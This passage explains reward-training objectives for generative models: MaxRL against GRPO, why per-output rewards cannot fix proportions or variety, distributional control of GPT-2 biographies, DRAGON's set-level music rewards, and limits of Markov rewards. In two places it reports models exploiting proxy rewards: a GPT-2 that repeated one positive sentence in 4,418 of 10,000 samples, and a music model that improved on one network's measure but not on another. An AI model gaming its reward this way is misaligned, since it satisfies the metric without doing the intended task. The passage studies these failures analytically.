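The paper's method, MaxRL, averages the log-probability gradients of the right answers to each question and ignores the wrong ones. This is supervised training on the model's own successes, with equal weight for every question that has at least one right answer. MaxRL then subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. In code, the only change from GRPO is to divide by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. With one right answer in four, the advantages are 3 and −1, versus 1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. Sampling more answers per question adds terms of the series,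 but in ordinary reward training it only reduces noise.

On image classification, where exact maximum likelihood training is possible, MaxRL closely matched it with enough samples, while ordinary reward training made little progress from a low starting score. On mazes, a small network trained with MaxRL on 4 samples per maze did better than one trained on expected reward with 128. MaxRL with 16 samples beat GRPO with 128.

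On grade-school mathematics, a model with 360 million parameters at first improved more slowly when trained with MaxRL than with the alternatives. The MaxRL model pulled ahead after about 30 passes through the data, and its pass@k fell much less.

The largest tests used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 math problems. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in pass@1. Its pass@k exceeded both GRPO's and the original model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out right answers, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to match MaxRL. Some of the narrowing debated in the dispute over pass@k may therefore come from the choice of objective rather than from reward training in general.

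MaxRL still learns nothing from a question unless at least one sample is right. At a pass rate of 0.01, a group of 16 answers contains no right answer 85% of the time. MaxRL also gives lucky guesses even more influence than GRPO does. A single right answer among 64 has an advantage of 63, compared with 7.9 under GRPO. In its current form, the method works only for rewards of 0 or 1.

### Proportions and variety

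Some aims are easy to express with a dataset but impossible to express with a reward for each output. Suppose a developer wants half of a generator's biographies to be about women. A biography of a woman earns a reward of a and a biography of a man earns b. If a fraction q are about women, the expected reward is

qa + (1 − q)b

If a model produces one output with probability q and reward a, and another with probability 1 − q and reward b, its expected reward is qa + (1 − q)b. This is linear in q, so the best q is 1 when a is larger and 0 when b is larger. When a and b are equal, every q is equally good. No choice of a and b therefore makes one half the unique optimum. For the same reason, expected reward does not increase with variety itself.

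A dataset in which half the biographies are about women does specify the proportion. The part of the average log-likelihood that depends on q is

0.5 log q + 0.5 log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.5, because the logarithm penalises the model heavily for making either kind rare.

A KL penalty also makes the objective nonlinear, so a reward can produce a chosen proportion. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, started with a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies it generated were about women. Reaching 50% means multiplying the odds by 12.5, which takes a bonus of about 2.5β for each biography of a woman. The same bonus would take a model that started at 20% to 76%. The right bonus therefore depends on how often the reference model already writes about women, and nobody could work it out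 from a single biography.

Their method finds such bonuses automatically. The developer specifies the average that each feature should have across all texts, such as 0.5 for being about a woman. The program then finds the distribution that meets these targets with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. The solution is a tilted distribution with one coefficient per feature, and the program estimates these coefficients by reweighting samples from the original model. A generator then learns to match this distribution by training on samples weighted by the ratio of their target probability to their sampling probability. This ratio is the reward from the likelihood formula, with the target distribution in place of the data.

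When the only target was 50% women, the share rose from 7.4% to about 36%. In another run, the team set targets for four professions at once:

| Subject of biography | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20% |
| Art | 40% | about 10% | 32% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The large increases fell well short of their targets. The method's target distribution has the right proportions by design, so the main difficulty was probably training the generator to match it.

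Khalifa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write very positive text with several methods, including Ziegler and colleagues' reward training with a KL penalty. Of 10,000 samples from the model trained with that method, 4,418 were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The sentence is positive and fluent, and a reward computed from one text at a time cannot measure repetition across samples.

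### Rewards for whole sets

A more direct solution is to score a set of outputs together. *DRAGON* (Bai, Casebeer and colleagues, 2025) did this with a diffusion model that generates music from text. One of its rewards was the Vendi score, which measures variety. A set with a score of 3 is as varied as three completely different pieces.

A score for a whole set doesn't show which pieces deserve credit. DRAGON works this out by swapping pieces between two batches that the model generates from the same prompts. The higher-scoring batch starts as the positive set and the other as the negative set. For each prompt in turn, DRAGON swaps the two pieces and keeps the swap if it raises the positive set's score. Training then makes the final positive set more probable and the negative set less probable, using a loss related to DPO's.

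Suppose the first batch is jazz, jazz, jazz and rock, and the second is jazz, folk, jazz and jazz. If pieces of the same genre count as identical, both batches have a Vendi score of about 1.8. Swapping the second piece in each batch moves the folk piece into the first batch and raises that batch's score to about 2.8, so the program keeps the swap. The folk piece earns credit for being different from the others, even if it is no better as music.

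The team also used Fréchet audio distance. A neural network converts each piece into a list of numbers, and the metric compares the average and spread of these lists for a set of generated pieces with those for a reference collection. Across 20 rewards, some for single pieces and some for sets, the trained model beat the original 81% of the time on the reward it trained on. With a suitable reference collection, listeners preferred the quality of the trained model's music 61% of the time, although its training used no human ratings.

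Rewards for sets can be poor proxies too. One model was trained to bring its whole output closer to a licensed music collection, as measured with one network. Over 1,000 random subsets of 40 pieces, its output was closer than the original model's 70.5% of the time by that measure, but only 1% of the time when measured with a different network. Its pieces had higher predicted human ratings than the original's just 51.4% of the time. When Bai and colleagues instead rewarded each piece separately, using the same network and collection, that figure was 78.3%. They note that rewards for sets are noisier to learn from, because it is unclear how much each piece contributed.

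### Rewards without memory

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves a different limit, this one on Markov rewards. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation, the action and what immediately follows, not on anything earlier. For example, an agent on a grid may be allowed to move in any of four directions, as long as it always moves in the same one. No Markov reward makes exactly these four behaviours the best ones.

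A reward that scores each word separately cannot require consistent spelling while leaving the writer free to choose British or American. In a text containing the words "colour" and "favourite", the two consistent versions must have the same total score, M, for both to be best. The two mixed versions use the same four spellings between them, so their scores add up to 2M. Neither can score more than M, so each scores exactly M, the same as the consistent versions.

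Abel and colleagues also created an algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward for a task or shows that none exists. They ran it on random tasks in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward. The share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike.

The theorem assumes a finite environment and deterministic behaviour. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that it concerns rewards that are Markov in the environment's own states. A reward for a finished text can depend on every word, so it can penalise mixed spelling within that text.

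If a reward is computed separately for each document and is the same for British and American spelling, a generator that alternates between them gets as much reward as one that always uses the same spelling. A reward computed on the whole set of documents could allow either spelling as long as every document matches. A dataset could specify British spelling or American spelling, but it couldn't express this rule.
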